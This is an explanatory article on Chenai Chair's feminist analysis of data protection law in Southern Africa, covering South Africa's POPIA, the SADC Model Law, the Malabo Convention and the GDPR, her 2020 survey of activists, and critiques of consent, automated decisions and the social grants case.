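# Chenai Chair's feminist approach to data protection and the My Data Rights initiative

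## Chair's early work and data protection law in Southern Africa

Chenai Chair is a researcher on gender and digital policy who has worked in South Africa and Zimbabwe. During a Mozilla Foundation fellowship in 2019–2020, she founded My Data Rights, a project that studies privacy, data and artificial intelligence from a feminist perspective. Chair argues that data protection laws in Southern Africa, many of them shaped by European models, overlook how data collection harms women and gender-diverse people. She also argues that these laws rely on consent even though many people are not free to refuse.

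Before turning to data protection, Chair worked on who could get online and at what price. Her 2014 master's thesis examined how women in the informal economy used mobile phones for themselves and their businesses, according to *Chenai Chair*, her author page on GenderIT, a feminist website on internet policy. At Research ICT Africa, a research organisation that studies digital policy, she then worked on young people's internet use and gendered barriers to access, with projects in five African countries. In "Access and Beyond", a column series for GenderIT, she wrote about how data prices and subsidised data services affected people in Rwanda, Nigeria, South Africa and Kenya. She next managed research on gender and digital rights at the World Wide Web Foundation, alongside the fellowship. She later worked at Mozilla, according to Creative Commons' *Chenai Chair*, a short profile in her own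 words.

The fellowship's main product was a paper on South Africa that shares the project's name, *My Data Rights*. When the Mozilla Foundation announced the paper, it directed readers to the My Data Rights website for the rest of the research. The site holds the paper, an inventory of AI initiatives in South Africa, and an essay on the study's feminist approach. Chair presents the site as a general resource on data rights in the podcast episode *A feminist approach to data privacy*.

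### What a data protection law does

A data protection law sets conditions for collecting, using, storing and sharing information about identifiable people. Suppose a clinic in Johannesburg opens a file on a new patient and records her address, HIV status and pregnancies. South African law requires the clinic to have a legal ground for holding the file, such as her consent or the need to treat her. The clinic must tell her what it is collecting and why, collect no more than that purpose requires, keep the file secure, and dispose of it once there is no longer a reason to keep it. She can ask to see the file and have mistakes corrected. If somebody steals the records, the clinic must inform her and the regulator. Health information counts as sensitive data, which the law protects more strictly, so the clinic has less freedom to share it with, for example, an employer.

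Chair's work starts from the fact that a leak affects patients differently, although these rules are the same for all of them. A leak may embarrass one patient, reveal to another's husband that she uses contraception, or disclose a name and gender that a patient no longer uses.

### Four legal texts and where they stand in 2026

South Africa's Protection of Personal Information Act of 2013 (POPIA) took full effect only in July 2020, and organisations had a further year to comply, so Chair was studying a largely untested law. Early in 2026, the country's Information Regulator began sending organisations notices that gave them 14 days to demonstrate compliance, according to Tech Hive Advisory's *Bimonthly Update on Privacy in Africa (January & February 2026)*. In March the regulator issued rules on health information for employers, insurers, medical schemes and pension funds, and it is working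 on amendments to the act, according to Tech Hive Advisory's update for March and April 2026.

The SADC Model Law is a non-binding template for national statutes. Ministers of the Southern African Development Community (SADC), a bloc of 16 countries, adopted it in 2012, and it appeared in print in 2013. The Media Institute of Southern Africa (MISA) reports that it still informed most data protection laws in the region, and that SADC is now revising it. MISA considers the law's non-binding status a shortcoming and contrasts it with the binding act that West Africa's regional bloc adopted. In April 2026, SADC presented stakeholders with a draft Data Governance Strategy meant to harmonise its members' rules.

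Most of those members now have their own data protection law. Paradigm Initiative, a digital rights group, named eleven in a statement carried by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre: Angola, Eswatini, Lesotho, Madagascar, Malawi, Mauritius, Seychelles, South Africa, Tanzania, Zambia and Zimbabwe. Botswana and Comoros bring the total to thirteen. Botswana's current law came into force in January 2025, as MyJoyOnline reported. Enforcement in Comoros was still theoretical, according to Tech Hive Advisory's update for May and June 2025, because the government had not set up the authority that its 2021 law provides for.

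The Democratic Republic of Congo is harder to classify. Paradigm Initiative lists it among the countries without a robust law, but its 2023 Digital Code contains data protection rules. Tech Hive Advisory's update for May and June 2026 reports that the country has clarified which uses of data need prior authorisation under that code. The total is therefore thirteen or fourteen of sixteen, depending on whether a chapter in a wider code counts. The two countries that clearly lack a law are Mozambique and Namibia. In Mozambique, officials were still preparing in August to send a bill to parliament, according to Lusa's *Mozambique* (2026). In Namibia, the minister responsible said this year that the government was finalising a bill, according to ITWeb Africa's *Namibia pushes cyber security reforms*.

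African Union heads of state adopted the Convention on Cyber Security and Personal Data Protection, usually called the Malabo Convention, in Malabo, Equatorial Guinea, in June 2014. Unlike the Model Law, it binds the states that ratify it. In *Gendered digital inequalities*, a book chapter based on the fellowship research, Chair gives 2020 figures of 14 signatures and eight ratifications and treats the convention as not yet binding. The treaty required 15 ratifications. Mauritania deposited the fifteenth in May 2023, as Power Law Africa's *African Union* (2023) reported, and the convention came into force that June.

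Uptake since then has been slow. The African Union (2024) listed 16 ratifications by July 2024. The Democratic Republic of Congo, Madagascar and Lesotho have since ratified, bringing the total to 19, though the campaign group Youth Democracy Cohort (2026) counts 20. Either figure is little more than a third of the union's 55 members. Chatham House's *The AU can help African countries adopt the UN cybercrime convention* (2025) attributes the slow uptake to the treaty's combination of electronic transactions, data protection and cybersecurity in one instrument, whereas African governments have generally legislated on cybersecurity and data protection separately.

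By these lists half of the SADC states have ratified. South Africa signed in 2023 but does not appear among them. Mozambique and Namibia do, and they are the same two countries that still lack a general data protection act, so ratification is a poor guide to what a person can actually enforce at home. (Mozambique does inspect organisations for compliance with some data duties under its Electronic Transactions Act.)

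The fourth text is the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the EU adopted in 2016 and has applied since 2018. It matters in Africa partly because it applies to foreign organisations that offer goods or services to people in the EU, and partly because it restricts transfers of personal data to countries whose protection the EU has not judged adequate. Kenya was in the last stages of talks on an adequacy decision in mid-2026. Cenfri's *Reassessing the role of data protection authorities in Africa* says African states have largely replicated the regulation since 2016, and notes that the European Commission itself proposed reforms to it in late 2025.

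The SADC Model Law is more protective than the GDPR on gender, which it includes in its definition of sensitive data. Karagianni (2025), in a feminist reading of the EU's AI Act, points out that the GDPR does not include gender among its "special categories".

Some African countries have data protection laws but no working authority to enforce them. *Data Governance Across Africa* (2026), a map by CIPIT, a research centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi, counts 44 African countries with data protection laws and 37 with working authorities.

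### The ideas Chair combines

Chair assembled a framework from several bodies of work because there was no ready-made feminist theory of data protection law to apply. *Feminist data protection*, the introduction to a collection of articles in the journal *Internet Policy Review*, states that the phrase is not an established term or field of study, and that legal doctrine and economics dominate discussion of data protection.

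Her demands come from the Feminist Principles of the Internet, 17 principles that activists first drafted at a meeting in Malaysia in 2014. They call for full control over one's own data, a right to anonymity, and a politics of consent that shapes the design and terms of service of internet platforms. By that standard, the patient's signature on the clinic's form does little to show consent unless she could have refused to sign and still seen a doctor.

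*Data Feminism*, a 2020 book by Catherine D'Ignazio and Lauren Klein, sets out seven principles for working with data. Researchers who follow them examine who holds power over data and challenge that power, question binaries such as the two gender boxes on a form, and keep data in context. They also draw on several kinds of knowledge, including lived experience and emotion. This approach allows Chair to treat an activist's account of harassment as evidence alongside a lawyer's reading of a statute.

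Intersectionality is the idea that gender inequality works differently depending on race, class, sexuality and where a person lives. Chair takes it from the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw, who set it out in a 1991 article on violence against women of colour, and from the sociologist Patricia Hill Collins, who separates four domains in which power operates. At the clinic, Collins's structural domain would be the statute, and the disciplinary domain would be staff routinely taking down details at a front desk within earshot of the queue. A data protection law mostly governs these two domains. The hegemonic domain would be the shared belief that an unmarried girl should not need contraception, and the interpersonal domain would be the receptionist who knows her mother.

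Chair takes the idea of data justice from Linnet Taylor and from Lina Dencik and her colleagues. This approach judges data systems by their effects on social inequality as well as by their compliance with privacy rules. For example, a lender might explain its terms, obtain consent and secure its files, but use a scoring system that turns down most women who earn their living informally. The lender could well pass an ordinary compliance check, but a data justice assessment would start with the effect on those women.

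In *Decolonisation and Afro-feminism* (2020), the Ugandan legal scholar Sylvia Tamale writes that Africans share the legacies of colonialism and racism but experience oppression differently according to ethnicity, class, sexuality, disability, marital status and other factors. For Chair's purposes, this is a reason to distrust a law copied from Europe and, just as much, a single "African" replacement that treats everyone on the continent alike.

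The five parts do not fit together perfectly. The Feminist Principles place control with the individual, but much of what data justice describes happens to groups. A woman with complete control over her own data can still be disadvantaged by a pattern that a model found in other people's data. Chair acknowledges both individual and collective injustice but does not work out which should take priority when they conflict. Nor could a legislator take the wording of a clause from any of the five. They are better for generating questions, which is mainly how Chair uses them.

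### The first essays

Chair put the argument to a general audience in a 2020 essay for Mozilla, "Are all equal in the eyes of AI?", also headed *Reframing South Africa's Fourth Industrial Revolution (4thIR) conversation for data rights*. She begins with #DataMustFall, a South African campaign to make mobile operators cut the price of mobile data, and argues that people's rights over their personal information deserve as much public attention as the price of going online. Her example is a breach at a major South African bank that affected 1.7 million accounts and exposed names, home addresses, telephone numbers and email addresses.

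In the essay, Chair criticises the South African government's programme for a "Fourth Industrial Revolution", a common label for growth driven by automation and AI. The government had set up a commission on the subject in 2019 and planned coding and robotics lessons for children from the age of six. Chair objects that officials framed these plans in terms of growth and jobs, although women might be the last to benefit. She wants policy also to protect people from discrimination and let them choose whether to be visible in data at all.

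The bank breach shows that customers had lost control of their information, but Chair gives no evidence that women fared worse than men. Breaches could harm women more, since a leaked home address that is only a nuisance to most people can endanger someone who has left a violent partner. In early 2020 this unequal harm was still a hypothesis, and Chair presented the essay as the start of a research project. Among other questions, she asked what a gender-responsive law would contain, by which she means a law designed and applied to take account of the unequal situations of women and gender-diverse people. She also asked whether the SADC Model Law and the Malabo Convention could guide such a law, or whether the GDPR would have more influence.

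Later that year Chair began a series for GenderIT. She planned three parts, and her author page lists two. In the first, which she wrote after mid-August 2020, she asked whether AI was worth studying in a region where only about 28 per cent of people used the internet, or whether the access gap should come first. The pandemic persuaded her that both needed attention, because governments were by then gathering health and location data on a large scale. She mainly argued that people debating these systems treated data as separate from the person it describes, and so missed the extra risks to women and gender-diverse people. South Africa's contact-tracing database, for example, used mobile phone records to follow infected people's movements, and a retired judge received weekly reports on everyone traced. Chair also pointed to women who had been stalked after in-person contact tracing. The judge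 might notice from the reports that a ministry was collecting too much data, but was much less likely to notice that a tracer had kept a woman's number.

In her second GenderIT essay, Chair defends her method and calls a feminist approach to research on AI "the only way". Her example is the design of her own South African study. Because hardly anyone had documented harm from AI in the country, she interviewed ten specialists and then surveyed 25 gender and sexual justice activists, using scenarios of possible harm to find out what worried them. This is a sensible way to bring up concerns that lawyers and companies had not raised, but it cannot establish how often the harms occur. Chair also overstates her case by calling the approach "the only way", since an ordinary statistical audit of a lender's decisions could detect bias against women without feminist theory, provided that someone had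 thought to look for it and the lender had opened its records.

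## The 2020 study of gendered harms and South Africa's privacy law

The *My Data Rights* paper, presented in its subtitle as a feminist reading of the right to privacy, appeared in 2020. The Mozilla Foundation announced it as a study of what a data protection law would have to contain to protect people from the gendered harms of AI, and of how civil society could help bring about such a law and make sure it works in practice.

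A peer-reviewed version, "Gendered digital inequalities", appeared as a chapter in *Data privacy law in Africa* (2024). It compares POPIA with the SADC Model Law, but its interviews and survey date from 2020, the year POPIA took effect. One respondent complains that the Information Regulator will have no enforcement powers until 2021. The chapter is best read as a record of opinion in 2020.

Chair's ten interviewees came from the technical, academic and legal communities. She wrote for GenderIT that their main theme was that policy and regulation struggled to engage with gender and local realities. She found the 25 activists for her survey by snowball sampling, in which early participants refer later ones. They included researchers, journalists, funders, sexual health workers and a bookseller, and between them they worked with women, LGBTIQ people, sex workers, disabled people and undocumented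 migrants. Chair sent participants a draft of the paper and still let them withdraw consent after they received it.

### Five scenarios

Each part of the survey described a way data or AI might cause harm and asked how this would happen in South Africa.

| Scenario | Answers |
|---|---|
| Collection of personal data | 24 worried about who has access, 22 about how others will use the data, 21 about where it is stored and processed |
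| Online monitoring and targeted advertising | All knew of the practice |
| Discrimination by algorithms | Half knew of it; 18 were concerned about privacy and data protection; 22 thought it important for South Africa |
| Cameras and facial recognition | 73 per cent saw a relevant privacy issue; 20 feared invasion of privacy; 16 saw a use against crime |
| Exposure of sexual orientation, or of the location of victims of violence | All knew of the risk; 90 per cent were concerned and found it relevant to their work; 24 wanted to know how to address it |

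Each of the 25 respondents is 4 per cent of the total, so the figures of 73 and 90 per cent cannot be shares of the whole group. Some people probably skipped questions (16 out of 22 would give 73 per cent, for instance), but the chapter does not give the number of answers to each question.

Twenty people feared the cameras would threaten their privacy and 16 saw a use for them against crime, so at least 11 must have held both views. These respondents were weighing the risk to their privacy against the risk of crime, in a country with high levels of violence against women. Several also feared that guards or police would use the cameras to treat Black people in wealthy areas as intruders, and one asked who was analysing the footage and how long they kept it.

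In their written answers, respondents explained why they worried about access. One helps people who want to end a pregnancy and reaches them through social media, where a leak could expose them to stigma. Others feared that opponents could use the location data behind advertisements to find them. A respondent who works on gender identity and sexuality reported advertisements and spam that amounted to harassment.

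A respondent also said that women who search online for abortion services seem to be steered to illegal providers. Abortion is legal on request in South Africa in the first twelve weeks of pregnancy, so if this is right, the advertising system is directing women away from safe care that they are legally entitled to. Chair treats this as one of the survey's most interesting insights but reports no test searches, so it remains one person's observation. A researcher could check it fairly easily by running the same searches from several phones and comparing the advertisers with the official list of clinics.

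On discrimination, five respondents named racial and gender bias in financial services as a major concern. One wrote that Black women would have no chance of getting a loan and that many people were probably excluded because of their address too. The scenario they were given included Amazon's hiring tool, which was biased against women, and job advertisements that favoured men. People who have just read such examples are more likely to name similar ones, so the answers show what informed activists feared once prompted.

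### The table of harms

The scenarios came from a collection of harms that Chair mapped over the year. The chapter's table includes:

- discrimination, both by systems that learn social bias from past data and by airport body scanners that treat some bodies as a threat;
- fake sexual videos, which mostly target women;
- anti-LGBTQI+ advertisements placed on LGBTQI+ platforms;
- digital assistants with female voices and submissive replies;
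- image systems that misidentify Black women;
- better-paid job listings that advertisers' algorithms show mainly to men;
- government surveillance, which is likelier to reach people who belong to several groups of interest at once.

Chair acknowledges that most of her examples come from Europe and America. This weakens the table as evidence about South Africa, though it affects some examples more than others. A fake video works the same way in South Africa as in Europe, but a hiring tool's bias depends on the records its developers used, and a South African employer's records might contain a different or worse bias.

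African evidence to fill the gap has emerged slowly. *Beneficial Visibility Agency and Inclusion in the Digital Public*, a qualitative case study that cites Chair's report, is the kind of research she asked for. It examines South Africa's increasingly digital social protection system through the experience of the women who depend on it. For credit and hiring, there are still more warnings than documented cases. Novazi (2025), in *Automated Decision-Making and the Right to an Explanation Under POPIA*, argues that automated systems could repeat South Africa's history of exclusion in credit scoring, employment and welfare, but takes a key example from Germany.

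### Chair's reading of the law against its text

Chair makes four main criticisms of POPIA, and they hold up to different degrees against the act that the South African Government (2013) gazetted.

Chair is right that POPIA refers throughout to "his, her or its" personal information. The act includes "its" because companies also have rights under it. She calls this wording discriminatory towards people who are neither "he" nor "she". The wording doesn't deprive anyone of protection, because the act defines personal information as information about any identifiable living person. A non-binary patient can demand their clinic file on the same terms as anyone else. Chair's complaint is about recognition, and Parliament had already shown that it could meet such a complaint when a select committee agreed in June 2020 to put non-binary language into the Cybercrimes Bill.

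POPIA's text supports Chair's claim that South African law does not count gender as sensitive. The act's general definition of personal information lists gender, sex, pregnancy, marital status and sexual orientation. The stricter rules for "special personal information" in section 26 cover religious or philosophical beliefs, race or ethnic origin, trade union membership, political persuasion, health, sex life, biometric information and criminal behaviour. They do not mention gender or sexual orientation, although "sex life" may well cover the latter. Chair is wrong to extend her claim to the SADC Model Law, which does count gender as sensitive, as she notes in her own comparison of the two laws.

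Adding gender to section 26 could obstruct the audits that Chair recommends, a problem the chapter does not discuss. Organisations may not process special information unless an exception applies. For race, the act makes an exception for measures that protect or advance people disadvantaged by unfair discrimination. Without a similar exception for gender, an employer that wanted to compare men's and women's pay would need another ground, such as consent or research.

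Chair's third criticism is that section 69, on direct marketing, does not cover profiling for targeted advertising. The section bans direct marketing by email, text message or automated call unless the recipient has consented or is already a customer, and a company may approach a stranger only once to ask for consent. Her reading is fair, because the act defines an electronic communication as a message that is stored until the recipient collects it, which fits an email much better than an advertisement in a social media feed. But other parts of the act do apply. People may object at any time to the use of their information for direct marketing, and a company that labels someone as seeking an abortion is handling health information, which section 26 restricts. In practice, though, a person has to know who holds the profile before she can object to it.

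The fourth criticism is that POPIA does not suit AI. Mozilla's announcement attributes this to the law being nearly two decades old, although Parliament passed it in 2013. However, section 71 deals directly with automated decisions. It prohibits decisions that have legal consequences for a person, or affect her substantially, if they are based solely on automated processing meant to profile her. The profile may concern her work performance, creditworthiness, reliability, location, health, preferences or conduct.

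The exceptions are wide. A company may take such a decision in connection with a contract if it has met the person's request, or if it lets her make representations and tells her enough about the underlying logic to do so. A law or code of conduct with suitable safeguards can also permit the decision. Novazi finds two further weaknesses. The act gives no explicit right to an explanation, and the word "solely" gives companies a reason to add an employee who approves whatever the system recommends. The German example concerns this second weakness, because the credit agency Schufa calculated scores but lenders took the final decisions. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that the score itself could count as an automated decision if the lender drew on it heavily. South African courts could read section 71 the same way, but they do not have to.

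Chair's comparison also wrongly implies that the SADC Model Law has no rule on automated decisions. The chapter has only a dash for that law in the relevant row, but Article 36 prohibits decisions that significantly affect a person if they rest purely on automatic processing meant to assess aspects of her personality. It makes exceptions for agreements and legal provisions that include safeguards, which must at least give her a chance to defend her point of view. Matamba and Chair quote the article in full in *African Union, Southern African Development Community and South Africa Legislation review*, which was part of Chair's own project.

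They also quote article 31 of the Model Law, which entitles people to information about the basic logic of automated decisions about them. POPIA includes a comparable duty only as a condition of one exception. The Model Law is therefore arguably stronger on this point, although a reader of the chapter would conclude the opposite. The drafters of Namibia's bill could copy both articles.

The chapter also makes a smaller error about data breaches, stating that neither law mentions privacy breaches and the later use of technology to make or spread intimate images. POPIA does not mention the images, but section 22 requires organisations to report breaches, as Chair notes in a table elsewhere. A feminist reading could have examined this section further, because it allows a clinic to post the notice to the patient's last known address. In a shared household, a husband may learn from the letter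 that his wife attended the clinic, even if whoever stole the data never revealed it.

### Why named categories fail: a loan application

Chair's most important legal argument is that modern systems can disadvantage women without using any information the law marks as sensitive. A credit-scoring example with invented numbers shows how.

A lender deletes names, gender and anything else that could identify people from the records of 1,000 past borrowers, half of them women, then uses the records to train a scoring model. The records still show how borrowers bought phone airtime. Of the 500 women, 300 bought it in small, irregular amounts because they lived on daily takings from informal trade, compared with 100 of the 500 men. Borrowers with this pattern had paid late somewhat more often, so the model gives them lower scores, and the lender refuses new applicants who show the same pattern.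 If the new applicants resemble the past borrowers, the lender turns away 60 per cent of women and 20 per cent of men.

POPIA does not apply to the training records, because it excludes information that nobody can trace to a person. It does apply when a market trader requests a loan and hands over her airtime history, but that history is ordinary personal information, so the stricter rules for special categories do not cover it. Making gender a special category would change nothing, because the lender never asks for her gender and the model never infers it. The model only gives weight to a habit that is more common among women than men.

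Section 71 helps her somewhat. It covers a refusal based on a computer's profile of her creditworthiness, and because the lender has not met her request, it must hear her representations and explain the logic behind the decision. She might learn that her airtime purchases counted against her, and show that she has always paid her rent on time. (If an employee signed off the refusal, the lender would argue that section 71 did not apply.) Even from a full explanation, she would learn only about her own application. To see the gap between 60 and 20 per cent, somebody would have to compare the results for all applicants and know which of them are women.

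POPIA treats using a stand-in for a trait, as the lender does, differently from inferring the trait itself. If a shop's software concludes from purchases that a customer is probably pregnant and the shop stores that conclusion, it holds information about her pregnancy and health, and POPIA's stricter rules apply to that information. Chair's chapter does not distinguish between the two situations, although the law restricts what the shop does, at least on paper, and provides hardly any protection against what the lender does.

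### What Chair recommends

Her recommendations follow from this problem better than her proposals about wording do. She wants impact assessments that take gender into account, in which an organisation identifies, evaluates and deals with a project's effects on the people whose data it uses. Before launching the model, the lender would compare refusals for women and men, look for a measure of reliability that treats informal traders more fairly, and check whether messages about late payments go to a phone that the applicant shares with her family. Regulations issued under POPIA in 2018 already called for impact assessments, but those assessments were meant to check compliance with the act's conditions, and the lender could pass one.

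Chair also calls for audits of systems in use and for easy access to the profiles that companies and states hold. Those who collect data should have to explain, in terms people can understand, what they do with it, including any use of AI. Financial decisions need particular care because they often rely on historical data. Civil society groups would advise on legal language, document harms with universities, run awareness campaigns and help review systems. She insists that the state or donors pay for this work so that the groups don't depend on the technical community they are meant to scrutinise.

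The chapter does not specify who must carry out an assessment, how large a difference between women and men is acceptable, or what happens to an organisation that finds a difference and launches anyway. Novazi, who argues mainly from legal doctrine, also recommends independent audits, along with an explicit right to an explanation. The agreement between two quite different approaches supports the case for audits.

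Some of this would not need a new statute. The Information Regulator can issue binding codes of conduct for a sector on its own initiative, and POPIA requires those codes to specify safeguards for automated decisions. A code for lenders could require them to publish refusal rates by gender. The regulator must invite submissions on a draft code, which gives civil society a formal way to take part, though no funding to do so. POPIA also requires organisations to get the regulator's authorisation before they process information for credit reporting, unless a code already covers the sector.

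### Whether data protection law is the right tool

Much of the table of harms arguably belongs to other branches of law. South Africa's Equality Act of 2000 prohibits unfair discrimination, including indirect discrimination, and the trader's real complaint is that the lender's rule disadvantages women without good enough reason. Fake sexual videos are a matter for criminal law. Since December 2021, the Cybercrimes Act has made it an offence to disclose an intimate image, including a simulated one, without consent. POPIA excludes purely personal or household activity, so it may not apply to a former partner who shares such an image. The submissive digital assistant can reinforce a stereotype without misusing anybody's data.

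The objection holds for the longer list but is weaker on credit, work and health. A claimant in an equality court needs facts about a system that only the company can inspect, and data protection law gives her a right to her file and sometimes to the logic behind a decision. Section 99 also lets her sue for compensation over a breach of the act, including for harm that is not financial, without proving intent or negligence. The regulator can bring the case at her request. A patient whose clinic exposed her HIV status could use the section now. Chair's chapter does not discuss it, although it may be the most useful provision in the act for the people she surveyed.

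### What South Africa has taken up

South Africa has adopted little of this programme. The criminal offence for intimate images addresses one item in the table of harms, but the bill that created it was already before Parliament when Chair was writing. The health information rules of March 2026 apply to information about pregnancy and HIV status held by employers and insurers. South African law does not require anyone to assess data systems for their effects on women or gender-diverse people.

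A national AI policy might have introduced one. Cabinet approved a draft for public comment on 25 March 2026, and the government gazetted it on 10 April. The law firm Werksmans criticised the draft for borrowing Europe's risk terms while leaving "high-risk" to be defined in later regulations and sector strategies. An organisation could not have told from the draft whether a credit-scoring model needed special scrutiny. News24 then found that the draft cited academic journals that did not exist. The communications minister, Solly Malatsi, confirmed that the reference list contained fictitious sources and announced the withdrawal on 26 April, according to SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026). The formal notice followed on 12 June, according to ITWeb's *SA’s draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026).

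Van Rooyen (2026) reports in *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline* that a new draft of the country's AI policy is due before cabinet by March 2027, and that the public can comment only after that. Members of Parliament are now considering a dedicated AI act. Whitehead (2026) reports in *SA Officials Fail to Brief Parliament on AI Policy Redraft* that in November the officials redrafting the policy told Parliament's communications committee they had no mandate to brief it.

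## The 2021 critique of consent and of laws modelled on Europe's

In July 2021 Chair turned from South Africa to the SADC Model Law, the regional template behind many of its neighbours' laws. In *Does data protection safeguard against gender-based risks in Southern Africa?*, a paper for the Heinrich Böll Foundation, Chair (2021) compares the Model Law with the GDPR and argues that both leave women and gender-diverse people at risk. She had not come across any earlier analysis of the Model Law from a gender perspective.

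### How European rules reached the region

The Model Law came out of the Support for Harmonization of the ICT Policies in Sub-Saharan Africa (HIPSSA) project, which began in 2008. The European Commission and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, funded the project. Two consultants, one of them Pria Chetty, drafted the data protection text with SADC's secretariat and the region's communications regulators. Stakeholders discussed the draft at a workshop in Gaborone in 2012, and ministers adopted it that November.

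HIPSSA then helped governments turn the template into national law. ITU's *Republic of Zimbabwe* lists missions to Harare in March and July 2013. On the July mission, Chetty (2013) explained the Model Law's provisions to the ICT ministry in *Presentation on Zimbabwe Data Protection Bill*. MISA credits the partnership between SADC, the EU and the ITU with the adoption of data protection laws in the region.

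Chair argues that trade also pushes African governments to match the GDPR, since the regulation reaches beyond the EU and Europe is Africa's largest trading partner. She overstates this when she writes that non-EU countries must comply to keep trading. A company in a country without an EU adequacy decision can still receive European data under approved contract terms. But the pressure is real, and SADC's *41st Summit Brochure* describes plans to review the Model Law and align it with international practice and EU principles.

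Chair objects that this assumes people everywhere have the same privacy concerns, and that governments end up paying more attention to the GDPR than to local needs. She gives no example of a legislature dropping a local need to align with the GDPR. Her best evidence is a clause on sexual offences in section 15(4) of the Model Law. She criticises the clause at length but does not trace it to Europe.

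There is a good case for borrowing from Europe's laws. Zimbabwe's *Cyber and Data Protection Act, 2021* follows the Model Law closely. It gives people the usual rights over their files and lets them withdraw consent to the use of sensitive data free of charge and without giving a reason. A law similar to Europe's also helps businesses, such as a call centre in Mauritius, win work that involves European customers' records.

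Weak regulators may matter more than borrowed wording. MISA finds that the region's data protection authorities lack money, technical skills and enforcement power, mostly because the laws that created them do not make them independent enough. It proposes a protocol that binds every member without ratification and a regional authority to assess national laws, which would bring SADC closer to the EU. An earlier draft of the template, ITU's *Southern African Development Community (SADC) Model Law on Data Protection* (2011), calls for an independent authority that includes judges and people chosen by human rights organisations. Zimbabwe's parliament gave the job to the telecommunications regulator instead. The Act formally protects the regulator from outside direction but does not guarantee a seat for anyone from a human rights organisation.

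### Consent in law and in feminist theory

The SADC Model Law, POPIA and the GDPR define consent in almost the same terms. The Model Law defines it as a specific, unequivocal, freely given and informed expression of will, and POPIA as a voluntary, specific and informed one. The GDPR requires a freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous indication of a person's wishes, through a statement or a clear affirmative action. For sensitive data, the Model Law requires written consent and the GDPR requires explicit consent.

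Chair argues that these definitions treat the person who clicks "yes" as the equal of the organisation asking. She contrasts them with a standard from Paz Peña and Joana Varon, whose 2019 paper applied feminist ideas about sexual consent to personal data. Under this standard, consent is an ongoing process and must be mutual and sincere. The parties need equal power and freedom to act, and anyone judging their agreement must consider its history and social setting.

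The GDPR already contains a good part of this. People can withdraw consent at any time, and the organisation has to prove that it obtained consent. Under Article 7, courts must take particular account of whether a service demanded consent to data processing it did not need. According to the recitals, which explain the articles, consent is not free if a person cannot refuse without suffering for it, and it is unlikely to be free where there is a clear imbalance of power, as there often is with a public authority. The GDPR therefore makes freedom a condition of consent, whereas Chair describes it as an assumption. Neither the Model Law nor POPIA explains "freely given" or "voluntary" in this way, so a closer copy of the European text would have served her purpose better on this point.

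Her standard does cover pressure from another person, which the GDPR's recitals do not address. They concentrate on the imbalance between a person and an organisation. A husband may insist that his wife accept a lending app's terms, for example, and the app's developer would see only that an adult had pressed a button.

The harder problem for Chair is that all these laws let organisations process ordinary personal data without consent, on grounds such as a legal duty, a public task or the organisation's own legitimate interests. A welfare agency, for example, does not need an applicant's consent to check her identity. If consent required equal power, hardly anyone could consent to what a state or a large company does with data, and organisations would switch to these other grounds. People would then keep, at most, a right to object, which under POPIA does not cover processing that a contract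 or another law requires.

The ITU's draft Model Law offers a partial answer. It allows the data protection authority to name cases in which even written consent does not lift the ban on processing sensitive data. Zimbabwe's parliament went further and required the regulator to name such cases. Because Zimbabwe counts marital status as sensitive, the regulator could bar employers from recording it for job applicants, even if the applicants consent in writing, which would remove the pressure to agree. Chair mentions that the law can override consent but does not pursue this as a remedy.

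Zimbabwe, however, weakened consent for ordinary data. Under section 10 of its Act, an adult's consent "may be implied", which is hard to reconcile with the Act's own definition of consent as specific and unequivocal. Implied consent probably serves to cover data processing needed to carry out a contract, for which the Act has no separate ground. But it could also allow a company to treat a customer's silence as agreement.

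### The social grants case

Chair's main example of people who cannot refuse consent is recipients of South Africa's social grants. She writes that this often led to the unauthorised use and exploitation of their data, and names the South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) and Cash Paymaster Services (CPS), the company SASSA hired in 2012 to pay the grants. The court record supports part of her account.

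In 2013 the Constitutional Court declared the award of the contract invalid, but it let the contract run so that payments would not stop. Its 2014 order required any new tender to keep recipients' data private and to allow its use only for paying grants or for other purposes approved by the minister. SASSA then promised to take over the payments itself by April 2017 but could not. Black Sash, a human rights organisation, went back to court.

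In its founding affidavit, Black Sash Trust (2017) asked for the same limit on use and for a ban on inviting recipients to "opt in" to sharing confidential information for marketing. It also wanted CPS and its affiliates to return the data when the contract ended and keep none of it, except where a recipient was still their customer. On 17 March 2017, the court kept CPS in place for another year to protect payments to more than 17 million beneficiaries (full judgment in Politicsweb's *Social grants*, 2017). It imposed the limit on use and the ban on opt-in invitations, but did not order the return of the data. The Constitutional Court of South Africa repeated the two data safeguards in a 2018 order.

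In the 2017 judgment, the judges dealt with an unlawful contract and an agency that had concealed its lack of preparation. They did not find that CPS had misused anyone's data. Ncamane reports in *Data protection and privacy for social assistance beneficiaries* that Black Sash complained to the UN in 2019 that Net1, the parent company of CPS, still held recipients' information. Ncamane considers this contrary to the court's order. That is doubtful if the complaint was only that Net1 held the data, because the safeguards restrict how companies use the data but do not require them to delete it.

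The case still supports Chair's argument, though not quite in the way she uses it. SASSA's power to collect the data never depended on the recipients' consent, so a better consent form would have changed nothing at that stage. Consent became important when a company wanted to use the same data to sell things. The court barred anyone from asking for that consent, rather than requiring clearer wording or a separate signature. This makes sense if people who depend on a grant are badly placed to refuse the company that pays it. The ban is closer to Peña and Varon's standard than anything in the statutes is. Its weak point is the exception for other purposes that the minister approves, since recipients have no say in those either.

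### Section 15(4) and people whose sexual conduct is a crime

Section 15 of the Model Law bans the processing of data about a person's sex life unless she consents in writing or an exception applies. One exception, in section 15(4), covers organisations whose main objective is the "evaluation, guidance and treatment" of people "whose sexual conduct can be qualified as an offence". For it to apply, a public body must recognise and subsidise the organisation. The public body must also specifically authorise the processing, after hearing the data protection authority's opinion, and set the duration of the processing and the conditions of supervision.

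The clause does not require a conviction or even a charge, and Chair points out that it does not explain "guidance and treatment". In a country where sex between men is a crime, a government could fund a religious group that offers to "cure" gay men and authorise it to keep files on them without their consent. It could do the same for a group that tries to reform sex workers. Chair adds that the clause could also affect people whose intimate images someone else has spread, because obscenity laws may make them offenders too.

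The text does not support some of her fears. She warns that national versions of the clause could lead to the seizure of websites that sex workers use, and cites the US authorities' seizure of the Redbook site in 2014. But section 15(4) only lets approved organisations process data and gives nobody the power to seize anything. Police investigating a crime would rely on other laws.

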